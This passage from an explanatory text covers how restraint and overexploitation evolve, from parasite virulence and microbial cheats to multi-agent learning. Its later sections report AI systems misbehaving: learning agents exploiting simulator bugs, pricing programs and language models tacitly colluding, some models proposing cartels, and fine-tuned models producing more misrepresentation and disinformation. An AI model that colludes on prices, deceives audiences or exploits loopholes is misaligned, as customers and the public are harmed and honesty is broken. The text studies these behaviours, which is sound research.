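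Within a single population, generosity does better. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study rules under which, whenever scores fall short of full cooperation, the opponent's shortfall is a fixed fraction $\chi$ of the generous player's own. The generous player never comes out ahead. Even so, when selection is weak, no other strategy has a selective advantage in replacing such a rule in a population of $N$ if

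$$\frac{N+1}{2N-1} \le \chi < 1.$$

For a population of 100, the lower limit is about 0.51. If an opponent's defections lower the generous player's score by 1 point, they must therefore lower the opponent's own score by at least half a point. In simulations that allowed every rule based on the previous round, selection strongly favoured generous rules of this kind in all but very small populations. In one comparison, populations spent over 100 times longer near such rules than chance would predict.

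Generosity may not last. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, find that populations can cycle when strategies change in small steps. Extortioners help move a population from selfishness to generosity, but other strategies can then undermine the generous ones.

Extortioners could also escape their main weakness by cooperating with each other and exploiting everyone else. Adami and Hintze calculate that one such strategy, which fixes its opponents' scores, would drive out unconditional defectors once it made up more than 20% of the population. But players using it need a reliable way to recognize each other, and Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be brief because opponents would evolve ways to counter that recognition.

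### How fast a parasite should kill

A parasite that kills its host loses its means of infecting others, even if nobody retaliates. But it must use the host's resources to spread. Wild, Gardner and West (2009) explain that models usually assume faster growth inside a host increases both transmission and the host's risk of death.

Let $\alpha$ be the daily rate at which the parasite kills infected hosts, a measure of its virulence, and $\mu$ the rate at which hosts die of other causes. Let $\beta(\alpha)$ be the number of new infections per day from one infected host when all other hosts are uninfected. If no host recovers, an infection lasts $1/(\mu+\alpha)$ days on average and causes

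$$R(\alpha) = \frac{\beta(\alpha)}{\mu + \alpha}$$

new infections. If transmission doubled whenever virulence doubled, faster killing would always increase $R$. An intermediate optimum requires diminishing returns, for example

$$\beta(\alpha) = \frac{0.9\,\alpha}{0.04 + \alpha}.$$

With $\mu = 0.01$, this gives:

| Virulence, $\alpha$ | New infections per day | Average length of infection | New infections in total |
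|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 67 days | 6.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 33 days | 10 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 11 days | 6.7 |

The best virulence is $\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.01} = 0.02$. *Revisiting implementation of multiple natural enemies in pest management* uses a formula of this form for a parasite with no competitors. The slow parasite in the table keeps its hosts alive longer but infects too few others in that time, and the fast one kills its hosts too soon.

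The optimum applies once an infection is well established and uninfected hosts are scarce. The strain with $\alpha = 0.02$ can then persist when only 10% of hosts are uninfected, and the other two need 15%. At the start of an epidemic almost every host is uninfected, and the strain with the highest early growth rate, $\beta(\alpha) - \mu - \alpha$, gets ahead. This rate is highest when $\alpha$ is about 0.15. It is then 0.55 per day, twice the rate of the strain with $\alpha = 0.02$, although each infection causes only 4.4 others.

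Experiments with lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, support this. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* reports that virulent strains did best early in an epidemic, and that strains that lie dormant in their hosts did better as infection became common. Early on, uninfected bacteria were plentiful, so virulent strains could waste hosts without penalty.

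### Rival strains in one host

A strain that shares its host with another can't preserve the host just by keeping its own virulence low. To extend the example, suppose each host carries two strains. Their average virulence determines when the host dies and how many others it infects, and each strain's share of the new infections is proportional to its own virulence. If both have a virulence of 0.02, each causes 5 new infections. If one rises to 0.04, it causes 6.4 and the other causes 3.2. If both rise to 0.04, each causes 4.5.

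This is a prisoner's dilemma between strains, and it doesn't stop at 0.04. As long as the strains are unrelated, each can always gain by being slightly more virulent than the other. Related strains behave differently because a strain that harms its neighbour is partly harming copies of its own genes. Let $r$ be their relatedness, which is 1 for identical strains and 0 for strains no more alike than any two in the population. Virulence then settles where

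$$\frac{\alpha}{0.04+\alpha} + \frac{\alpha}{0.01+\alpha} = \frac{2}{1+r}.$$

With $r = 1$ this gives 0.02, the same as for a single strain. With $r = 0.5$ it gives about 0.043, and with $r = 0$ there is no solution, because virulence keeps rising.

Several experiments have tested the first step in this argument, that virulent strains outcompete milder ones inside a shared host. In *Virulence and competitive ability in genetically diverse malaria infections*, de Roode and colleagues (2005) infected laboratory mice with mixtures of strains of the rodent malaria parasite *Plasmodium chabaudi* and used genetic tests to count each strain separately. The more virulent strains had the advantage. When mosquitoes fed on the infected mice, the mix of strains in the mosquitoes matched the mix in the blood, so the strains that did better inside the mouse also infected more mosquitoes.

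In *Within-host competition in genetically diverse malaria infections*, Bell, de Roode and colleagues (2006) found that the more virulent a strain was relative to its competitor, the less it suffered from competition. In *Transmission stage investment of malaria parasites in response to in-host competition*, Wargo, de Roode and colleagues (2007) infected two breeds of mice with a virulent and a mild strain together. They counted the parasite's transmission stages, the forms that mosquitoes pick up, separately from the forms that multiply in the blood. When competition suppressed a strain's growth in the blood, its transmission stages generally declined too.

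Another rodent malaria parasite, *Plasmodium yoelii*, doesn't fit the pattern. *Within-host Competition Does Not Select for Virulence in Malaria Parasites* reports that in mice infected with both a mild strain and a moderately virulent one, the mild strain eventually excluded the other. The researchers suggest that whichever strain dominates the first week provokes a stronger immune response against itself, which reduces the competition its rival faces. Mosquitoes could still pick up the infection at that late stage, so the strain that dominated early did not necessarily transmit most.

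Even the *P. chabaudi* results don't prove that competition made these parasites virulent, because the experiments compared existing strains and did not follow the evolution of virulence over many generations. The review *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* also describes virulent strains of this parasite as more productive than less virulent ones even when each has a mouse to itself, so competition adds to an advantage they already had.

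### Local and wide migration

If parasites kill too many of the hosts near them, the distance parasites travel affects which parasites suffer from the loss. In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and his colleagues tested this with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and T4, a virus that kills it. They kept bacteria and viruses in a large network of small, separate populations. In one treatment, they moved samples only between neighbouring populations, and in the other between any two.

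Two types of virus evolved, rapacious and prudent. Rapacious viruses displaced prudent ones when they competed for the same bacteria, but prudent viruses were more productive when they had the bacteria to themselves. Prudent viruses dominated when migration was local, because a rapacious virus that has used up its bacteria is then mostly surrounded by its own descendants, which face the same shortage. Rapacious viruses evolved when migration was unrestricted, because they could keep reaching populations where prudent viruses had left bacteria to exploit.

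Nahum, Harding and Kerr, in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, found that local migration alone may not be enough for restraint to evolve. They grew three strains of *E. coli*. The producer strain makes a poison that kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant strain, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer. If the resistant strain grows faster, it eventually harms itself, because it crowds out the producers and so lets the sensitive strain recover and displace it.

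The researchers moved samples between wells on a laboratory plate every 12 hours, then tested how well the resistant bacteria competed with their ancestors. Competitive ability was lowest when all three strains were present and migration was local. It was significantly higher when migration was unrestricted, or when migration was local but the resistant strain lived alone. In computer simulations with all three strains, shuffling the wells that held only resistant bacteria removed much of the restraint. Fast growers still provoked a reaction, but it no longer fell mainly on their own patch.

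Low competitive ability is only indirect evidence of slow growth, though the team ruled out some other explanations, such as fewer cell divisions in that treatment.

A parasite that uses its hosts with restraint doesn't always kill them slowly. Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017), in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, studied viruses that must burst a bacterium to get out of it. Among the viruses they used, the fast-killing ones competed better inside a host but transmitted less. The team kept 24 sets of 12 small populations, gave each population either one viral strain or two, and transferred the viruses to fresh bacteria every 8 or every 24 hours. The longer interval made hosts scarcer.

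When hosts were scarce, viruses that killed in about 28 minutes won, whether or not they shared a population with a rival strain. With more hosts and a single strain in each population, the average time to kill was about 31 minutes. Leggett and colleagues argue that the fast killers were the prudent ones in this case because they spread less and so used up hosts more slowly. They caution that their choice of starting viruses forced this outcome, since the only ones with low transmission also killed quickly.

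In *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency*, Sato et al. (2024) use a general model to predict that pathogens become more virulent in host populations that live under different conditions and are linked by movement than in a uniform population.

### Evolutionary suicide

Restraint survives in these cases when enough of the harm from excess falls on the agent or its kin. Suppose excess brings an agent a gain $g$ and causes total harm $h$, of which a share $s$ falls on the agent or, weighted by relatedness, on its relatives. Excess spreads if $g > sh$, even if $h$ is much larger than $g$. Retaliation raises $s$ if the players are likely to meet again, and local migration raises it by keeping relatives together. If $s$ is close to zero, selection can favour a trait that destroys the whole population, which biologists call evolutionary suicide.

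A model of soil microbes gives a particularly clear example. The microbes produce enzymes that break down dead matter into food, which any microbe nearby can absorb. In *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, a mutant that spends a fraction $\varphi'$ of its resources on enzymes grows at the rate

$$(1-\varphi')\,G(d) - m,$$

where $d$ is the amount of food available, $G(d)$ is the growth it allows, and $m$ is the death rate. One mutant among very many hardly changes $d$, so it always gains by making less enzyme. If the others spend 20%, a mutant that spends nothing multiplies 25% faster before deaths. Its descendants take over, the next mutants have the same advantage over anyone still making enzymes, and food declines until an isolated population dies out. In a small population, chance can sometimes let the enzyme makers take over instead.

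The two strains sharing a host seem to be heading the same way. Once both have a virulence above about 0.85, even if all other hosts are uninfected, an infected host infects fewer than one of them on average, and the parasite disappears. But the example assumed that every host carries two strains. As a parasite becomes rare, more hosts would carry only one, and in those hosts selection favours lower virulence again, so a gradual decline can reverse. *Revisiting implementation of multiple natural enemies in pest management* nevertheless reports simulations in which two or more parasites evolve together and at least one drives itself extinct.

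Self-correction is less likely if the population collapses suddenly. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* describes a common type of model in which a population evolves past a tipping point and can no longer sustain itself. It also describes a model in which a predator adapts until a competing species can invade, and the invasion wipes out the predator.

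Evidence from living populations is much thinner than the theory. The most direct comes from experiments by Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer on *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose cells gather and form spores together when food runs out. Some strains cheat by contributing little while forming more than their share of the spores. They mixed cheats with normal bacteria and put them through repeated cycles of starvation and growth. In some mixtures the cheats persisted without much effect on the total population. In others only the cheats died out, and in others the whole population did.

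A collapse doesn't by itself show that the population overexploited its resource. Phage populations in well-mixed laboratory cultures also typically collapse, but *Stable coexistence and transport of lytic phage infections with migrating bacterial hosts* (Marchi, Khalek and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to an arms race in which the bacteria evolve resistance. The cause is even harder to establish for whole species, because nobody can rerun their extinctions without the suspected trait, the way Fiegna and Velicer could rerun theirs without the cheats. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists large bodies in mammals, self-fertilization in plants and asexual reproduction in animals as traits that may benefit individuals while making their species more likely to go extinct.

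## What learning agents do when trained against one another

Computer programs can learn by trial and error much faster than parasites and bacteria evolve, and researchers can record every step. Since 2017, several teams have trained programs together in simulated games and markets, with each program pursuing only its own score. Competition made some programs more skilful and led others to attack each other when doing so raised their scores. Programs that set prices often learned to keep them high, which removed the protection that competition is supposed to give customers.

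### How agents learn together

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent repeatedly observes its situation, acts and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. The agent acts mostly at random at first, then gradually favours the actions that led to the highest total reward. A discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count toward that total. The agent is single-minded by construction, because only the reward shapes what it learns.

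An agent that learns alone usually faces a stable problem, in which the same action in the same situation keeps giving the same results on average. Under certain conditions, a simple method called Q-learning is then guaranteed to find the best policy eventually. This guarantee fails in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn at once. A shop might learn that charging 9 wins most customers from a rival that charges 10, but this no longer works if the rival has meanwhile learned to charge 8. No general theorem guarantees that such agents will settle on stable policies, or that those policies will form a Nash equilibrium if they do, so researchers mostly have to run the system to find out.

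The best-known early successes came from games that one side wins and the other loses. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s improved by playing against itself, and later programs used this method, called self-play, to master Go. An agent in self-play always has an opponent of about its own strength. In 2017, researchers at the AI company DeepMind began to use similar agents to study conflicts in which both sides can gain or lose.

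### Apples and wolves

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents in two simple video games. In one, Gathering, the agents collect apples for one point each, and each apple grows back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam at its rival. Hitting the rival twice earns no points but removes it from the game for a while, leaving the attacker alone with the apples.

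After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back more slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer. Most of the settings where individual and joint interests conflicted had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, with attacking as defection.

In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. A wolf can catch it alone, but both earn more if they are close together at the moment of capture. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger.

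Larger neural networks, which can learn more complicated behaviour, made the agents less cooperative in Gathering, where they attacked more, and more cooperative in Wolfpack, where they made fewer solitary captures. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that the larger networks helped agents learn whichever strategy was harder, whether or not it was cooperative. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, coordinating a hunt is harder than chasing prey alone.

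In both games, more patient agents, those with higher discount factors, cooperated less. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience instead favors cooperation, because players who value the future have more to fear from retaliation. In Gathering, patient agents probably attacked more because an attack takes time now and brings in more apples only later, when the attacker has them to itself. Even patient agents did not learn to attack when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them.

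### Twelve harvesters

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) changed the apple game so that agents could destroy the supply. An empty spot with more than four apples nearby has a 10% chance of growing an apple at each step. With one or two apples nearby the chance is 1%, and with none it is zero until the game restarts.

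An agent that trained alone learned to harvest sustainably, with a policy close to optimal. It bore the whole loss from any apple it took too early. When twelve agents share the apples, each gets the whole benefit of picking one but bears only part of the loss, much like a parasite strain that shares its host with other strains.

The twelve agents went through three stages. For about 900 games they were clumsy, and apples stayed plentiful. They then became efficient harvesters and stripped the map of apples. At the worst point they collected fewer than half as many apples per game as when they moved at random. After about 1,500 games the harvest began to recover, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level.

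The apples recovered because the agents attacked one another. An agent could use a beam to remove another from the game for 25 steps, and the agents learned to do this first when apples were scarce and later when they were more plentiful. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the game ended. The agents were not rewarded for conservation, so the healthier stock was a side effect of each agent trying to get more for itself. They also attacked more than was good for the group. Late in training, an agent always earned more by using the beam, but the group earned most when seven agents did not use it.

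In another version, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. It drove the others out of part of the map and harvested that part sustainably, while the others mostly depleted the rest. When all twelve had beams and the map had walled areas with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance took far more than its share for a long time. On one such map the others never caught up, though all twelve had started with the same abilities.

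The agent that trained alone had a smaller map than the group of twelve, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the number of harvesters. Researchers still use games of this kind, and *SocialJax* (2025) is a software suite for evaluating learning agents in them.

### Hide-and-seek

The usual example of rivalry building skill is *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Its agents played hide-and-seek in teams of one to three, in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders scored 1 point if all of them were hidden and lost 1 if the seekers could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, but earned nothing directly for doing so.

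Each new tactic gave the other team a reason to find an answer:

| Games played, roughly | Team | New tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Early on | Both | Chasing and running away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Building a shelter out of boxes and locking it |
| 100 million | Seekers | Using a ramp to climb into the shelter |
| 110 million | Hiders | Locking the ramps at the edge of the area first |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climbing onto a box from a locked ramp and riding it to the shelter |
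| Later | Hiders | Locking every box before building |

The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. Agents could ride boxes only because a quirk in the simulator let them push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. Other agents exploited small errors in the simulated physics, and some hiders ran out of the playing area behind boxes they carried as shields. The experiment shows that a rival's defence can keep an agent searching until it finds such a loophole, but not that rivalry is necessary, since agents that train alone also find them.

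The skills the two teams learned did not raise their combined score, which was always zero because one team's gain was the other's loss. As with the two cement works at the quarry, much of each side's effort only cancelled the other's. The hiders' score kept falling even after they learned to lock every box, probably because small teams often ran out of time to do it.

Baker and colleagues compared these agents with others that had no opponents and earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. The curious agents moved boxes a great deal when the researchers counted only the boxes' positions as new, but much less when everything in the scene counted. Rivalry gave the agents a reason to use the tools without the researchers having to single them out. However, an agent cannot play hide-and-seek alone, so the comparison is between rivalry and curiosity.

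The skills also transferred poorly. On three of five new tasks, agents trained on hide-and-seek learned faster and scored higher than both curious agents and agents that started from scratch, but the differences were small. The hide-and-seek agents were slightly worse than the curious agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight.

### How pricing programs learn to collude

Unlike hiders and seekers, who gain nothing from a truce, two sellers can both earn more if both keep prices high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether programs would discover this without being told to collude and with no way to communicate except through prices.

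In their main simulation, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and customers can buy either product or neither. If each firm considers only the current period, both charge about 1.47 in the Nash equilibrium and earn 0.223 each. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 on each. The programs know none of this at the start. Each one learns as follows:

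1. It keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices that the two firms might have charged last period, and a column for every price it might charge now. With 15 possible prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, there are 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging price $a$ after the pair of prices $s$.
2. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate in the current row, but with probability $e^{-\beta t}$ in period $t$ it picks a price at random. In the main experiment, this probability is 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.
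3. The two chosen prices determine its profit $\pi$ and the next row, $s'$.
4. It updates the cell it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.15 and $\delta$ is 0.95. Suppose the cell holds 6.00, the firm earns 0.32, and the best estimate in the next row is 6.20. The term in brackets is then 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.21, and the cell rises to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 6.21 = 6.03.

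The session ends when neither program's preferred price in any row has changed for 100,000 periods. To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues compare the average profit $\bar\pi$ with the profits from the Nash equilibrium and from monopoly:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

On a scale where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means that the firms earn as much as a monopolist would, the average over 1,000 sessions was 0.85. When the researchers varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented, the average stayed between 0.70 and 0.90.

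Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms maintain by punishing anyone who cuts them. High prices alone don't prove collusion, because badly trained programs might have missed the chance to undercut each other. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period and watched what happened.

In a typical case, both programs had been charging 1.78. Whatever the size of the forced cut, the other program lowered its price to about 1.54 in the next period, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. If the cut was to 1.58, the program that made it earned about 0.355 in that period instead of 0.323, but only about 0.25 in the next, when both charged roughly 1.55. The cut was unprofitable overall in more than 95% of cases.

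The programs never learned to punish a price cut forever, as the unforgiving player does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A pair that did so would soon have been stuck with low prices, because one of them would have cut its price by chance while both were still experimenting. Calvano and colleagues also trained programs that could not remember past prices, and others that gave no weight to future profit. Neither kind could profit from a threat of punishment, and both charged close to competitive prices.

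Adding rivals weakened the collusion but did not end it. The average $\Delta$ fell from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Some of that fall may come from poorer learning, since with four firms the table has over 750,000 cells. When the researchers let three firms experiment more, $\Delta$ rose to about 0.75.

In a simpler market, *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) finds that the most successful Q-learning programs adopt win-stay, lose-shift, the rule that outlasts extortion in large populations. When people competed against the programs, results varied greatly because people used many different strategies.

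Not everyone accepts that punishment explains the high prices. Strategies that aren't collusive can also make prices dip and then recover after a forced price cut. The title of *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), an audit of punishment in Q-learning programs, suggests that prices may stay high without punishment. The cause makes little difference to customers, but it matters to a regulator trying to bring prices down.

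### Whether this could happen in a real market

With typical settings, the programs of Calvano and colleagues needed about 850,000 periods of learning to settle, which is 97 years if prices change once an hour. Profits began to rise very early, though the gains were modest at first and grew gradually.

A firm could train its program in a simulation first, as developers do with programs that play Go, but each pair of programs arrives at its own way of coordinating. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, $\Delta$ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then rose nearly to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

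*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that a more advanced class of algorithms can learn collusive pricing much faster than Q-learning in the same simulated market, though only in some runs. But *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment in which a faster learner based on a neural network exploited a slow Q-learning program instead of colluding with it.

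Critics also doubt that the simulations resemble real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes research in which collusion broke down when programs moved from the market they trained in to a different one. It reports that enough random experimentation prevents collusion, and that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning widely.

Some of the added realism has made little difference. Random changes in demand lowered $\Delta$ only to between 0.70 and 0.80. In Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues' *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, firms could not tell whether low prices came from a rival's cheating or from weak demand. The programs still learned to collude, with temporary price wars after both cheating and weak demand. A rival that entered and left the market at random lowered $\Delta$ further, to below 0.60, and the programs then failed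 to punish many price cuts effectively.

### Language models as sellers

Large language models largely avoid the objection about training time, because a firm can use one without first training it on a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of them in a market modelled on that of Calvano and colleagues. They instructed each model, in everyday language, to maximize long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation or telling it that its competitor was a computer.

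The models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. In their latest revision, from August 2026, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than those in the original experiments. They call this collusion, using the word more broadly than Calvano and colleagues do, to cover any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without being designed to. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also uses the broad sense but warns that high algorithmic prices are not the same as collusion in the narrow sense.

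Small changes in the wording of the model's instructions had large effects. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, which any business owner might write without any thought of fixing prices. Another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level.

The models also wrote out their reasoning, which often mentioned the danger of a price war. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers reset a session to an earlier point, replaced the model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the session continue. The model then set substantially higher prices. Sellers tended to respond to a rival's low price by setting low prices too, and this response faded over several periods. Nobody yet knows what in the models' training makes them avoid price wars.

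These models could not talk to each other, but Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* that models able to exchange emails sometimes propose a cartel outright.

### More sellers and less similar ones

Most of these experiments pit identical or similar programs against each other, but real competitors differ in their software, data and plans. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether collusion survives such differences. They began with a model of how patient sellers have to be to keep colluding.

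The model can be applied to the two cement firms that compete on price. Each charges 60 in the Nash equilibrium and earns 900. If both charge 75 instead, each earns 1,012.5. A firm that goes back to 60 while the other stays at 75 earns 1,125 once, and then 900 in every later period, because its rival never trusts it again. Collusion lasts only if both firms have a discount factor of at least

$$\frac{1{,}125 - 1{,}012.5}{1{,}125 - 900} = 0.5.$$

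A single impatient firm is therefore enough to end collusion, and so is poor information. If one firm notices only a quarter of the other's price cuts, the other gets away with cheating more often and will keep its price at 75 only if its discount factor is at least 0.8.

Keppo and colleagues then tested these predictions with DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model, in a market with the same demand and costs that Calvano and colleagues used. They ran each condition ten times. Two patient sellers settled at 1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price of 1.47. When the researchers instructed one seller to care only about current profit, the average price was 10% above the competitive level. When one seller couldn't see its rival's past prices, the average was 7% above.

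Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program kept the two from settling on a common price within 1,000 periods, and their prices ended 2 to 8% above the competitive level. But a larger and a smaller version of the language model, both patient, reached almost the same high price as an identical pair, though they took more than twice as long. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, so a difference in capability can help sellers coordinate by giving each a role.

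The team also varied the number of patient sellers from two to five. They compared every price with 1.47, which gave increases of 22%, 36%, 11% and 3%. However, 1.47 is the competitive price for two sellers, and it falls as more enter the market. If the other features of demand stay the same, their formula implies the following:

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Increase over competitive price | Monopoly price |
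|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 |

By this measure, three sellers charged as much as a monopolist, and even five charged well above the competitive price. The five never settled on a common price, and their figure is the lowest price any of them charged in the last period, averaged over the runs. Four or five sellers do find it harder to collude than three, as Keppo and colleagues say, but adding sellers restored less competition than the percentages in their paper suggest.

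The runs were too short to show how long high prices would last. A run ended as soon as all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 periods, so a later price war would not appear in the results.

Evidence from real markets also suggests that similarity matters. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, which found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. Fish and colleagues, however, still found high prices when firms used different pricing agents. The two results may be compatible, since the effect seems to depend on how the agents differ. In the experiments with DeepSeek-R1, giving sellers models of different sizes did little to lower prices, while giving them different planning horizons or different data brought prices down. Firms that buy the same pricing service would probably have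 the same planning horizon and data, however many firms there were.

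## How language-model agents behave among rivals and alone

A program that only sets prices has few ways to misbehave. A language model that runs a business also writes advertisements, bargains with suppliers and answers complaints, so it can lie, make threats and break promises. Since 2025, several teams have looked for misconduct among such models in competition and found a good deal of it. But models that run a business without rivals also lie, and none of these experiments isolates the effect of rivalry.

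### Training models to please an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title alludes to Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models to write messages that an audience would prefer. The models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, are small by current standards. Each has about eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions for each task were to stay faithful to the source. A model wrote two versions of each message. GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, then played twenty audience members with different personalities and chose a version for each of them.

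El and Zou trained the models on these choices in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate the version most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions.

Each trained model then competed with its untrained self on 1,024 new items per job. The gains were modest. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of the time after text feedback, and Llama's sales pitches won 56.3% after rejection fine-tuning. Qwen's sales pitches barely improved, winning 50.1% and 50.5% of the time under the two training methods. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches from the untrained model and the one trained with text feedback, and the participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices,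 or 56.2%.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content. The last column gives the relative change after rejection fine-tuning and after text feedback.

| Harmful content | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | +57%, +40% |
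| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% | +6%, +14% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | +22%, +27% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% | +26%, +26% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | +12%, +12% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% | +6%, +8% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | +6%, +16% |
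| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% | +27%, +40% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | +139%, +189% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% | −15%, −29% |

Some of the large percentages rest on very few messages. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 57%, from 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. GPT-4o was too inconsistent to measure such a small gap well, since it flagged 7 of the untrained model's pitches on one pass and 10 on another. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose much more clearly, from about 17 posts to 49.

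The categories are also broad. A message counted as disinformation if it contained any figure missing from the source. One post put the death toll from a bombing at 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78. Populist language meant phrases such as "take back", which appeared in about a quarter of campaign statements before any training.

Success and harm didn't always go together in El and Zou's experiments, although they describe the overall pattern as competitive success accompanied by worse conduct. Rejection fine-tuning gave Qwen its largest relative rise in misrepresentation but almost no advantage in sales. Llama's social media posts became more popular, winning about 52.5% of the time, while its disinformation fell. In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from rejection fine-tuning and the rise from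 text feedback. Their election figures combine Llama's result for votes with Qwen's results for disinformation and populism.

They repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language again rose, by 18% and 19% on average. But average disinformation in campaign statements didn't change, encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly, and disinformation on social media fell in three of the four cases. The audience partly determined which kind of misconduct was rewarded, as did the drivers who wanted lax inspections.

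It is unclear whether rivalry caused any of this, because both competing messages came from the same model. A monopolist who wanted more persuasive advertisements could run the same training. El and Zou had no comparison group trained without competition, and they would need at least two. The first would learn from how much the audience liked each message on its own. The second would learn to imitate messages picked at random, in case any further training on a model's own writing makes it less accurate. If misrepresentation rose equally in all three groups, neither rivalry nor training for approval would be the cause. If it rose by the same amount in the competing group and the first comparison group, but not in the second, training for approval would be the cause.

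Competition may still matter earlier, by giving companies a stronger reason to do this kind of training. The simulated audience also made misconduct easier than it might be in a real market, because its members never saw the source and couldn't tell that a claim was false. El and Zou point out that real users could check claims against what they know and punish fabrications.

### Emails between rival vending machines

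Experiments with simulated businesses address the question more directly, because the same models can run a business with or without rivals. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, a single model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, set prices and handle complaints.

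In Vending-Bench Arena, several models, usually four, run vending machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. Each starts with \$500, pays a \$2 daily fee and goes out of business if it misses the fee ten days in a row. The models can see one another's prices and stock, exchange emails, and send each other money or goods. Their instructions are to run the business profitably, with no guidance on honesty or collusion.

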